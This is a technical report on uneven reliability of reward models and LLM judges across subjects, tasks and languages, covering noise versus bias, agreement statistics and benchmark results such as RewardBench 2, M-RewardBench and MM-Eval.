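# Uneven reliability of reward models and automated judges across inputs

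## What does it mean for an evaluator to be noisier on some inputs?

Developers of large language models need scores for far more text than people can read, so other models do most of the scoring. Some are *reward models*, which are networks trained on human comparisons to return a number for a prompt and response. Others are *judges*, which are ordinary language models given written instructions to grade a response or pick the better of two. In this report, *evaluator* means either kind. Evaluators' scores help determine which answer a user sees and which behaviour a model learns to repeat in training.

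An evaluator can give the answer to a short physics question almost the same mark on every reading, but give a physics essay a different mark each time. Statisticians call this noise *heteroskedastic*, meaning that its size depends on the input. It causes problems because the procedures that use the scores generally treat them all as equally reliable.

### Where a score comes from and where it goes

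A reward model starts from comparisons. Annotators see a prompt $x$ and two responses, and mark the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain for statisticians. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

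$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A gap of one gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of three gives it 95%. To build the evaluator, engineers take a pretrained language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to maximize the predicted probability of the choices people made. Because the formula uses only the gap between rewards, adding five to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the fit, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

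A judge needs no such training, only a prompt. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) print their full prompt in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. It gives the model the role of a university physics examiner, along with the question, the student's response and the marks available. The model must return a whole number in a fixed format. Variants of the prompt add a reference solution or sample essays with known marks. A judge also has a *temperature* setting, because a language model writes by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. At zero, the model picks the most likely token at each step, and higher values allow less likely ones.

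The simplest use of a score is *best-of-N*: sample N responses to a prompt, score them all, return the one with the highest score. Nothing about the model that wrote them changes. Reinforcement learning does change it. Here the model under training, called the policy $\pi$, writes responses, and an algorithm shifts its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Since the scores are imperfect, the standard objective also charges the policy for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the version that existed before this stage of training:

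$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\,[s(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $s$ is the evaluator's score, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly drifting is penalized. It is the same for all inputs, so the penalty does not depend on how reliable the evaluator is on each input.

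### Bias and noise

Write $r^*$ for the quality that the evaluator ought to measure, the *true reward*, and call any set of inputs that share a trait (a language, a subject, a length) a *region*. For an input in region $g$,

$$s(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b_g + \varepsilon(x,y)$$

The *bias* $b_g$ is the average error in the region. The *noise* $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error, which averages zero within the region and has standard deviation $\sigma_g$. Calibration by group, of which multicalibration is a strict form, aims to correct the average error and does not by itself reduce the noise.

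*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses a version of this equation with no bias term. The noise is Gaussian, varies in size between prompt-response pairs, and is independent from one pair to the next. The independence assumption is doubtful, because a network that overrates one response will probably overrate a close paraphrase of it too.

Here are invented numbers for an evaluator with two regions:

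| Region | Share of test pairs | Errors on five responses | Average error | Spread (σ) | Accuracy on pairs one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | −0.7, −0.4, +0.1, +0.3, +0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 92% |
| B | 20% | −2.8, −1.6, +0.4, +1.2, +2.8 | 0 | 2.0 | 64% |
| Both | 100% | | 0 | | 86% |

(The accuracy column assumes bell-shaped, independent errors. The gap between two scores then has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, and the evaluator gets a pair right whenever the noise fails to reverse a true gap of one.)

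The average error is zero in both regions, so a check for bias would not detect a problem. The evaluator gets more than a third of pairs wrong in region B, yet its overall accuracy is 86%, the same as that of an evaluator with $\sigma = 0.64$ everywhere. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of the test set. If half the pairs came from each region, it would be 78%.

Unlike noise, a constant bias within a region doesn't affect comparisons between responses from that region. If every error in region B were one point higher, the accuracy there would still be 64%, because the extra point cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The bias matters when someone compares responses from different regions, such as a long answer and a short one, or compares a score with a fixed threshold.

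In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges marked 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest averaged 189 points below. Yet all twelve correlated with the human marks about equally well, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant offset doesn't change a correlation.

### Three sources of noise

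**People disagree about the label.** The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by treating the reward as fixed and the choice as random. When two responses' rewards differ by one, it predicts that people will choose the lower-reward response 27% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, also describes an alternative in which the reward itself is noisy, by an amount that depends on the input. In that case, more noise moves the predicted preference closer to 50%. If the noise on each response's reward has a standard deviation of 2, a gap of one gives the higher-reward response a preference of about 62% instead of 73%.

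Human markers also disagree more on some inputs than on others. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, all three markers agreed on 77% of 1,151 structured questions, most of them worth one or two marks. On essays, the markers' rankings barely agreed, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.05. Those essays may not have a single true reward.

**Limited data and randomness in training cause errors in reward scores.** Banerjee and colleagues point out that preference datasets are small compared with the underlying language model's pretraining data, and that reward models are trained on random batches with few passes over the data. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. The variance of the ten scores for a single response ranged from about 3 to 14, depending on the response. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses also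 varied across models, so the models differed by more than a constant.

Their ten models were ten output layers on one shared, frozen network, so the experiment leaves out any variation that separately trained networks would add. An older experiment gives an idea of how large that variation could be. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on data like their training data but diverged on unfamiliar data. Two models built on language models from different pretraining runs would pick different winners out of 16 responses more than half the time.

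**Judgements change on repetition.** *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for evaluators of agents that operate computers, reports that running the same judge again on the same input at temperature 0.7 flips 6–9% of verdicts, while overall accuracy stays the same. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, re-scored 9,045 answers per model five times at the same temperature. The average score moved by at most 0.0017, but only 86–90% of answers got the same score all five times. The changes cancel out in averages over thousands of items, but not in the individual scores that best-of-N and reinforcement learning use.

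Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably make a judge's scores repeatable, and the remaining variation differs greatly between inputs. Yeadon and colleagues ran one judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, repeatedly at temperature zero. On the structured questions, 89–93% of marks were identical across five runs. None of the 60 essay scripts received the same total in all six runs. The typical standard deviation was about 3 marks out of 100, and some scripts' totals varied by as much as 15.

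### Fixed error and redrawn noise

The variation in a judge's scores from one run to the next is *redrawn noise*, because each judgement draws a new error. Training leaves a different kind of error, called *fixed error*. A trained reward model does the same arithmetic on the same text each time, so if it overrates an essay by 1.2 points once, it will overrate that essay by 1.2 points every time.

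The error can still be called noise because it varies across both essays and retrained models. Within a region, the next essay has an error of −0.7 and the one after that +0.3, and the errors scatter around the regional average. A second reward model fitted to the same data with another random seed might underrate the first essay by 0.4. In both cases, the first essay's error of 1.2 is one draw from a distribution with spread $\sigma_g$. But for anyone who has one evaluator and one output, the error is fixed and is effectively a bias.

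Training also fixes the effects of label disagreement in the model. If two annotators happened to choose oddly on the only comparisons of a certain type, the fitted weights will reflect those choices every time the model is used.

So the noise term has two parts:

$$\varepsilon_t(x,y) = f(x,y) + \xi_t(x,y)$$

where $f$ is the fixed error and $\xi_t$ is the noise redrawn at judgement $t$. Averaging $k$ independent judgements of the same output divides the variance of $\xi$ by $k$ and leaves $f$ exactly where it was. For a deterministic reward model $\xi$ is zero and $f$ is everything. Judges have both.

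The essay experiment by Sunkavalli allows a rough comparison of their sizes, because every judge marked every essay three times (at temperature 0.7):

| Component of the score | Share of variance | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Essay (and its prompt) | 60.2% | quality, plus any error all judges share |
| Judge | 16.7% | bias over the whole set |
| Judge with prompt | 1.0% | bias on one essay topic |
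| Judge with essay | 14.3% | fixed error |
| Replication | 7.8% | redrawn noise |

Fixed error has a standard deviation of about 59 points and redrawn noise about 43, so a single call to a judge has a combined standard deviation of 73. Averaging three calls reduces this to 64, but no number of calls can reduce it below 59. Sunkavalli writes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate." The 59 is probably too low, because if all twelve judges overrate an essay for its confident tone, the calculation counts their shared error as part of the essay's quality.

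The difference between the two parts matters most when something is optimized against the score. Suppose a policy produces a response whose score has a large positive error. If the error is redrawn each time, the same response will probably score lower when scored again. If the error is fixed, the response is overscored by the same amount every time, so training can keep pushing the policy towards it.

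### What the usual measures can detect

*Accuracy*, for a reward model, is the share of test pairs in which the response people preferred gets the higher score. For a judge, it is the share of verdicts that match the human label. Fixed error, redrawn noise and biases that don't cancel all affect accuracy, so low accuracy in one region doesn't show which of them is the cause. Accuracy also falls when the pairs are harder to tell apart or the human labels are less reliable, even if the evaluator's own noise is the same.

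*Repeatability* is the evaluator's agreement with itself when it scores the same items again. It detects only noise that changes from one run to the next, so a deterministic reward model has perfect repeatability however bad its scores are. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found judges that were almost perfectly repeatable but biased toward one position. They showed each pair of responses in both orders, so an unbiased judge should pick the first response half the time overall. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose one position about 62% of the time. Most of the 21 judges were far less biased, but repeatability alone would have ranked these two among the best.

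*Chance-corrected agreement* deals with the fact that two raters who label at random will still agree sometimes. *Cohen's kappa*, for two raters, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected if each labelled at random while keeping their own label frequencies. Zero means no better than chance, one means perfect agreement. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to any number of raters. For each item it takes the share of rater pairs that agree, averages this over items, and corrects for the agreement expected from the raters' pooled label frequencies.

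Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score a lot. If two raters agree on 86% of items and each uses two labels equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.72. If they still agree on 86% of items but each says "acceptable" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.22. A lower kappa in one subject or language can therefore reflect a more lopsided mix of labels, a noisier evaluator, or both.

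Published kappas are also hard to interpret without knowing what went into them. On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues report that their best judge matched the human label 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51, and they attribute the drop to chance agreement. With three possible labels (first, second, tie) and chance agreement near one third, correcting for chance would lower 0.85 only to about 0.77. Much of the remaining drop probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out.

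Like accuracy, kappa against human labels cannot distinguish bias from noise. Kappa among judges has a further weakness. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that judges with a shared bias agree with each other because of it. If five judges all favour the longer answer, their Fleiss' kappa goes up. The same holds for any fixed error they share, and repeating or pooling their verdicts will not expose it. Exposing it requires a standard from outside the panel, such as careful human marks. Comparing retrained copies of an evaluator, one of several ways to estimate its noise, exposes only the errors that the copies do not share.

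## How much does reliability vary between subjects and tasks?

A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picks the right one of four responses 92% of the time on safety prompts, but only 45% of the time on prompts with exact formatting instructions. Gaps of this size are common in studies that report results by type of task. Their causes are harder to establish. An evaluator can do badly in a domain because its scores are noisy or biased towards the wrong kind of response, because the items are hard, or because the people who labelled them disagreed.

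### RewardBench 2

Both figures are for a benchmark that *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user questions. In most domains the evaluator must find the one correct response among four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

The labels come from a different source in each domain. Short programs check whether a response followed an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u". In mathematics, Malik and colleagues took a majority vote among answers and then checked every item by hand. For factual questions, they kept a label only if two language models agreed on it. For the focus domain, they produced off-topic responses by having models answer slightly altered prompts.

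Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, asked judges to score each response from 1 to 10, at temperature 1 and with reasoning off. They compared the score from a single call with the mean score from eight calls. The last column gives Malik and colleagues' figures for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

| Domain | Items | GPT-5.4, one call | GPT-5.4, mean of 8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one call | Claude Sonnet 4.6, mean of 8 | Skywork V2 (Llama) |
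|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 441 | 87.3% | 92.1% | 84.2% | 88.0% | 96.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 475 | 76.4% | 86.7% | 71.6% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| Focus | 495 | 70.1% | 81.8% | 72.1% | 83.2% | 98.4% |
| Mathematics | 183 | 61.2% | 74.9% | 75.3% | 89.0% | 77.6% |
| Instruction following | 159 | 34.0% | 44.7% | 38.1% | 52.9% | 66.3% |

All three evaluators do worst on instruction following, but they differ in how the other domains rank. After averaging, mathematics is Sonnet 4.6's best domain and GPT-5.4's second worst.

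Averaging eight calls removes most of the noise that changes from call to call but leaves the fixed error, so comparing the paired columns roughly separates the two. GPT-5.4's error rate falls by more than two fifths on factual questions, from 23.6% to 13.3%, but by only about a sixth on instruction following, from 66% to 55%. Programs wrote the instruction-following labels, so human disagreement can't explain the remaining errors there, most of which are probably fixed.

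But the split overstates the noise, because Lail and Markham count ties as errors. With whole-number scores, GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of items in a single call, compared with 4.5% after averaging. Single-call accuracy could have been up to ten points higher if a coin toss had settled the ties, and the total gain from averaging across all domains was only 9.8 points.

The wording of the prompt matters about as much. Lail and Markham added one sentence telling the judge to check that the mathematical reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. GPT-5.4's single-call accuracy in mathematics rose from 61% to 73%, but Sonnet 4.6's eight-call accuracy fell from 89% to 75%.

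Measured reliability on a task also depends on the test. Skywork's 66.3% on instruction following in RewardBench 2 is the highest among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same reward model on IF-RewardBench, where evaluators rank responses by how well they follow instructions. Skywork's rankings had an average correlation of 0.13 with the reference order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model acting as a judge, reached 0.41, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.51. On RewardBench 2 as a whole, Skywork scores 84.1% and Qwen3.5-27B scores 81.1%.

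Further training can also make an evaluator's reliability more uneven across tasks. *VERA* (2026) describes judges that were repeatedly retrained on general judgements and chat preferences, with no separate safety objective. Accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety items fell from 81% to 50% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81% to 57% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

### Mathematics and code

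People or programs can verify answers in mathematics and code, so few labels are disputed. *JudgeBench* (2024) uses verifiable answers to label pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), GPT-4o scored 68% on mathematics and 49% on coding, where guessing gives 50%. Current judges score much higher. In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), two Qwen3.5 models scored between 79% and 94% on mathematics and between 86% and 100% on reasoning, depending on the scoring method and on which model wrote the responses.

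PPE Correctness, another benchmark with verifiable answers, has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each. *Diffusion Reward Models* breaks down results by task for several older reward models, including InternLM2-7B, which scored 73% on competition mathematics, 55% on graduate-level science and 44% on short Python programs. A newer Skywork V2 model, built on Qwen3-8B, averages 75% across the benchmark, up from 61% for a 2024 Skywork model of similar size.

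A judge's reliability can depend more on a problem's difficulty than on its subject. On *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus judged 92% of pairs correctly on the easiest programming problems, 75% on the middle group and 47% on the hardest. The judge had to choose one response from each pair, so 47% is no better than guessing.

Low accuracy on hard items can come from small gaps between the responses as well as from larger noise. In the invented example above, region B's noise of $\sigma = 2$ gave 64% accuracy on responses one point apart. An evaluator with $\sigma = 0.5$ would also get 64% on responses a quarter of a point apart. Small gaps could explain much of the low accuracy in chat, where both responses are often acceptable. They are a less likely explanation in code, where one program works and the other doesn't, so the judge's own errors must be larger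 on the hard coding problems.

Some of those errors come from bias. Independent noise pulls pairwise accuracy towards 50% but can't push it below, except by chance in a small sample. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes hard pairs in which the style favours the wrong response. The best reward model at the time got only 28% of these right in mathematics and 31% in code, so it usually chose the better-presented answer. Newer models have largely overcome this. Chen and colleagues list an average RM-Bench accuracy of 92.8% across all difficulty levels for Skywork V2 (Llama).

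*FormalRewardBench* (2026) is a test on computer-checkable proofs. Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a small model trained as a judge, was right on 94% of items when the flawed proof contained inserted Python code, but on only 20% when the flaw came with a justification in ordinary language.

### Law, medicine and other expert judgements

Only some legal tasks have a fixed answer. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks for *LegalRewardBench*. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote a marking rubric for each task. Rules or a language model then scored the responses, and a human checked each pair. The benchmark keeps only the pairs on which the human agreed with the automatic score, which probably removes many of the disputed cases.

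| Legal task | Pairs | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Skywork V2 (Qwen) | Agreement between two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of rules | 306 | 91.8% | 93.0% | 77.1% | 76% |
| Understanding documents | 228 | 81.4% | 78.7% | 70.6% | 70% |
| Analysis of facts and evidence | 377 | 87.0% | 88.1% | 84.1% | 65% |
| Predicting decisions | 296 | 87.5% | 73.0% | 79.7% | 76% |
| Drafting documents | 124 | 82.7% | 81.9% | 72.6% | 96% |

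The humans agreed almost completely on drafting, so disputed labels are unlikely to explain why Opus 4.7 got 17% of pairs wrong. They agreed least on analysis, yet the evaluators did well there. However, the human agreement figures are weak evidence because Huang and colleagues double-checked only 5% of pairs. For analysis, this is about 19 pairs, which gives a standard error of 11 percentage points.

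Huang and colleagues also gave the judges a reference answer, which helps show whether missing knowledge caused the errors. With a reference, Opus 4.7 rose from 81% to 90% on understanding and from 88% to 96% on decisions, but only from 83% to 85% on drafting. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 65% on drafting. A reference answer is less useful when many different documents would be acceptable.

Errors in the labels lower the measured accuracy of even a very good evaluator. Suppose an evaluator's true accuracy on pairs is $a$, and a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, independently of the evaluator's own mistakes. Then

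$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With $a = 95\%$ and $e = 10\%$, the measured accuracy is 86%. The size of this effect depends on what the annotators are judging. *Diffusion Reward Models* analyses MultiPref, a dataset in which several people compared the same responses. At least two people had opposite overall preferences on 46% of pairs, but all the annotators agreed on harmlessness 87% of the time.

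When people agree on a judgment, errors can be attributed more to the evaluator. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which covers text and images, humans exceed 90% accuracy, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reach 66–75%.

The widest comparison of judges with human labels is older. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, ran 11 models on 20 datasets with over 70,000 items. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for categories and with rank correlation for graded scores. Where several people had labelled each item, they also estimated a human ceiling, which is how well a single person agrees with the pooled human labels. Here are some of the results for GPT-4o:

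| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the response that follows an instruction | kappa | 0.84 | |
| Checking summaries for factual consistency | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Rating generated recipes | correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Rating English–German translations (2020 data) | correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Labelling replies in conversations on set topics | kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
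| Medical safety | kappa | 0.01 | |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o is no longer a strong judge, but we can still learn about the tasks from how well people agreed with one another. On recipes, GPT-4o agreed with the pooled ratings better than a single person did. On the topical conversations, people agreed fairly well with one another but GPT-4o hardly agreed with them, so the low agreement is mostly due to the judge.

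The two safety results have different explanations. On medical safety, many models wrote an explanation instead of giving a rating. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid answers with random ones, which pushes kappa towards zero, so the low figures for some models partly reflect failure to answer. On the chatbot conversations, the low ceiling shows that people disagreed a lot. Disagreement and noise alone would leave kappa near zero, but all six models with reliably valid answers scored below zero, from −0.09 to −0.24. The models and the annotators seem to have applied different standards or read the labels differently.

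On graded tasks, every model also agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. A judge validated on crowd workers' labels may therefore be less reliable in a specialist field than it appears. Expert labels can be unreliable too, as with the physics essays, which three markers ranked almost independently of one another.

### Separating a grader's lean from random variation

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, have proposed a statistical model that takes such disagreements apart. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, call AI judges *autograders*, and have people and autograders mark the same responses. In their model, each mark reflects a hidden quantity $\phi$, which is the sum of several effects:

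$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{item}} + \beta_{\text{grader, item}}$$

The model term accounts for some language models writing better answers than others, and the item term accounts for some questions being easier. The grader term is the systematic lean, so a positive value raises all of that grader's marks. The last term is a grader's lean on a particular question.

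A set of cutpoints $c_j$ turns $\phi$ into a mark:

$$P(\text{mark} \le j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c_j - \phi)}}$$

The grader's marks vary randomly even when $\phi$ is fixed. If the cutpoints are one unit apart and $\phi$ is in the middle of the band for a 6, the grader gives a 6 about 24% of the time, a 5 about 20% of the time, and a 7 about 20% of the time. The Bayesian fitting method gives a range of plausible values for every effect as well as a best estimate.

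Dubois and colleagues then estimate how well the graders would agree without their individual tendencies to mark high or low. They subtract the grader term, simulate new marks and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and can handle graded scores. In their example, alpha starts below zero and rises substantially after the subtraction, so most of the disagreement came from the autograders marking lower than the people. Because all the data are simulated, the example shows that the method can recover such a tendency, but not how large it is in real judges.

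To study uneven reliability, an analyst could replace the item term with a domain term. The grader-by-domain effect would then estimate the bias $b_g$ relative to the human markers. To estimate the noise $\sigma_g$ as well, the analyst would need to let the random spread differ by domain, because the formula assumes it is the same everywhere. If each grader marks each response only once, the leftover variation will mix errors the grader would repeat on a second marking with noise that would change.

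### Telling the causes apart

Each possible cause calls for a different extra measurement on the same items:

| Possible cause | What to add | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn noise | Several judgements of each response | Averaging them removes many of the errors |
| Fixed error in one evaluator | Several retrained or unrelated evaluators | Each repeats its own verdict, but they differ from one another |
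| Bias | Pairs that differ in one trait, such as length | Errors mostly favour the same trait |
| Hard items | Results from many evaluators on each item | Nearly all of them fail on the same items |
| Human disagreement | Several independent labels per item | People often contradict one another |

If nearly all evaluators fail on an item, the item may be hard, the evaluators may share a bias, or the label may be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page provides some of the data needed to distinguish these explanations, with item-by-item results for 188 evaluators. Repeated runs and repeated human labels are rarer, and few studies have both for the same items in several domains.

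### How many labels one domain needs

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent items is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GPT-5.4 scored 44.7% on the 159 instruction-following items. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.447 \times 0.553 / 159} = 0.039$, or 3.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 7.7 points either side of the score. Lail and Markham got 7.9 points by resampling the items. JudgeBench has only 90 mathematics pairs, so even a judge that gets 88% of them right has an interval of nearly 7 points either side.

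If an evaluator is about 80% accurate, estimating its accuracy to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 250 labelled items, and to within 3 points about 680. Comparing two domains takes more, with about 900 items needed in each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 80% accuracy at the 5% significance level. These figures count distinct items, so running a judge eight times on 159 items gives 1,272 judgements but still a sample of 159.

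Expert labels at that scale are expensive. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, try to get more out of 5 to 50 human labels when the aim is to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. Their method works as follows:

1. Have the judge and several other language models score all the items.
2. Draw 20 random subsets, each as large as the labelling budget allows.
3. In each subset, calculate how well the judge agrees with the other models.
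4. Choose the subset where this agreement is closest to its value on the full set, and have people label only that one.

Tests of the method used five judges and 15 sets of human ratings of stories, summaries and medical text. On average, its estimates were 18.7% closer to the true value than estimates from a random subset, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. For one medical dataset, it needed 25 labels instead of 50, which saves $1,041.67 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour.

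Metric Match's benefit is much less certain in a single use than on average. It had the lower average error in 84% of the comparisons but beat random selection in only 54% of individual trials. With 50 labels, it beat random selection in slightly less than half of the trials on two of the four agreement measures. Its advantage seems to come mainly from avoiding the occasional very unrepresentative subset, which matters most when a domain has few labels.

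## How much does reliability vary between languages?

Reliability is easier to compare between languages than between subjects. Different subjects need different questions, but researchers can translate the same questions and answers into another language and keep the content nearly the same. Evaluators still often give the same answer different marks in different languages. The problem is usually worst in *low-resource* languages, which have little text for training models.

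### The same correct answers in 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges on five tasks: questions about a passage, school mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. Together the datasets cover 25 languages, and each dataset has the same items in all of its languages. The judges marked the datasets' reference answers, so every answer was correct in every language. The instructions stayed in English, apart from the name of the language being judged. Judges gave either a yes/no verdict on correctness or a grade from 1 to 5.

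Fu and Liu measured each judge's consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, treating its verdicts in each language as if they came from a separate rater. They report an average of about 0.3, but their full results are somewhat lower, averaging 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, averaging 0.34 on yes/no verdicts.

These kappas are hard to interpret because a good judge should call every answer correct, which makes chance agreement very high. Working backwards from kappa gives the approximate share of items on which two languages got the same verdict:

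| Judge and task | Answers judged correct | Fleiss' kappa | Implied agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, passage questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Aya Expanse 32B, passage questions | 96.9% | 0.30 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, but on passage questions its verdicts changed with the language far more often than GPT-3.5's did. Llama's verdicts on translation were inconsistent by both measures. Fu and Liu report no repeat runs within a single language, so some of the disagreement could be random variation between runs rather than an effect of language.

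Agreement with the English verdicts was much weaker in some languages than in others. On passage questions, Cohen's kappa with English was between 0.30 and 0.61 for German and Spanish. On mathematics, it was as low as 0.002 for Telugu. However, Telugu, Swahili and Bengali appear only in the mathematics dataset, where the judges were generally inconsistent, so the task may explain part of the difference.

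Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Among versions of Qwen 2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the 14-billion version graded translations more consistently than the largest. Fu and Liu also conclude that multilingual training doesn't directly help, but their evidence is a single model, Aya Expanse, which was trained specifically for multilingual use. It averaged 0.27 on yes/no verdicts, the same as Qwen 2.5 72B, which has more than twice as many parameters. Asking for an explanation helped a little, raising GPT-4o's kappa for grades on passage questions from 0.25 to 0.32.

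Fu and Liu propose a majority vote among Llama, Qwen and Aya as a remedy. They compare the vote with the least consistent of the three models on each task, and against that baseline average kappa rises from 0.15 to 0.29 on yes/no verdicts and from 0.13 to 0.20 on grades. But the vote beat its most consistent member in only two of ten comparisons. Qwen alone would have given average kappas of 0.27 on verdicts and 0.21 on grades.

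### Accuracy by language

Fu and Liu used only correct answers, so their results can't show whether a judge would notice a wrong one. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, tested this with pairs of good and bad responses. They put an English benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning through Google Translate, had people check the results, and removed items that depended on English. Here is the accuracy of two judges and three reward models in some of the 23 languages:

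| Language | GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | Llama 3.1 8B (judge) | URM Llama 3.1 8B (reward model) | BTRM Qwen 2 7B (reward model) | Tülu 2.5 13B (reward model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.7% | 66.0% | 79.8% | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| German | 84.5% | 65.5% | 79.3% | 73.2% | 74.5% |
| Chinese | 83.1% | 62.7% | 79.0% | 72.0% | 65.7% |
| Arabic | 83.7% | 63.3% | 76.7% | 70.4% | 61.9% |
| Persian | 81.9% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 64.4% | 57.7% |
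| Greek | 82.7% | 63.3% | 73.3% | 60.5% | 57.1% |
| Hindi | 83.2% | 64.3% | 72.9% | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Hebrew | 82.4% | 64.1% | 64.0% | 70.3% | 57.2% |

The judges' scores varied far less across languages than the reward models' did. On average, judges scored about 3% lower in other languages than in English, while reward models scored more than 8% lower. The size of the drop also depended on the task, with URM falling 21 points on ordinary chat and 7 on reasoning.

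These models are old, and *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer evaluators, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, outperform them on the same benchmark. But the benchmark leaves out low-resource languages, which are the hardest cases. *Lost in Translation* (2026) notes this gap and adds Bengali and Kazakh in its own test of judges that handle images as well as text.

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, included four low-resource languages, which they define as those making up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In their safety test, the evaluator should prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. Most of the twelve evaluators did badly at this even in English. Three that did well in English had these accuracies:

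| Language | Resource level | Prometheus 2 8x7B (judge) | Skywork v0.2 (reward model) | URM (reward model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 89% | 91% | 78% |
| Italian | High | 81% | 90% | 77% |
| Arabic | Medium | 49% | 83% | 66% |
| Thai | Medium | 58% | 78% | 58% |
| Galician | Low | 73% | 87% | 78% |
| Swahili | Low | 35% | 66% | 41% |
| Basque | Low | 32% | 65% | 43% |

Each figure is based on about 90 pairs, so small differences mean little. But Prometheus scored too far below 50% in Swahili and Basque for noise to be the whole explanation. It was biased towards the harmful answer in those languages.

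On mathematics, accuracy was often higher in low-resource languages. GPT-4o chose the correct solution 90% of the time in Telugu and 78% in English. Son and colleagues think this is because the model that wrote the solutions made more obvious mistakes in its weaker languages. So the responses may not be equally hard to judge, even when the questions are translations of each other.

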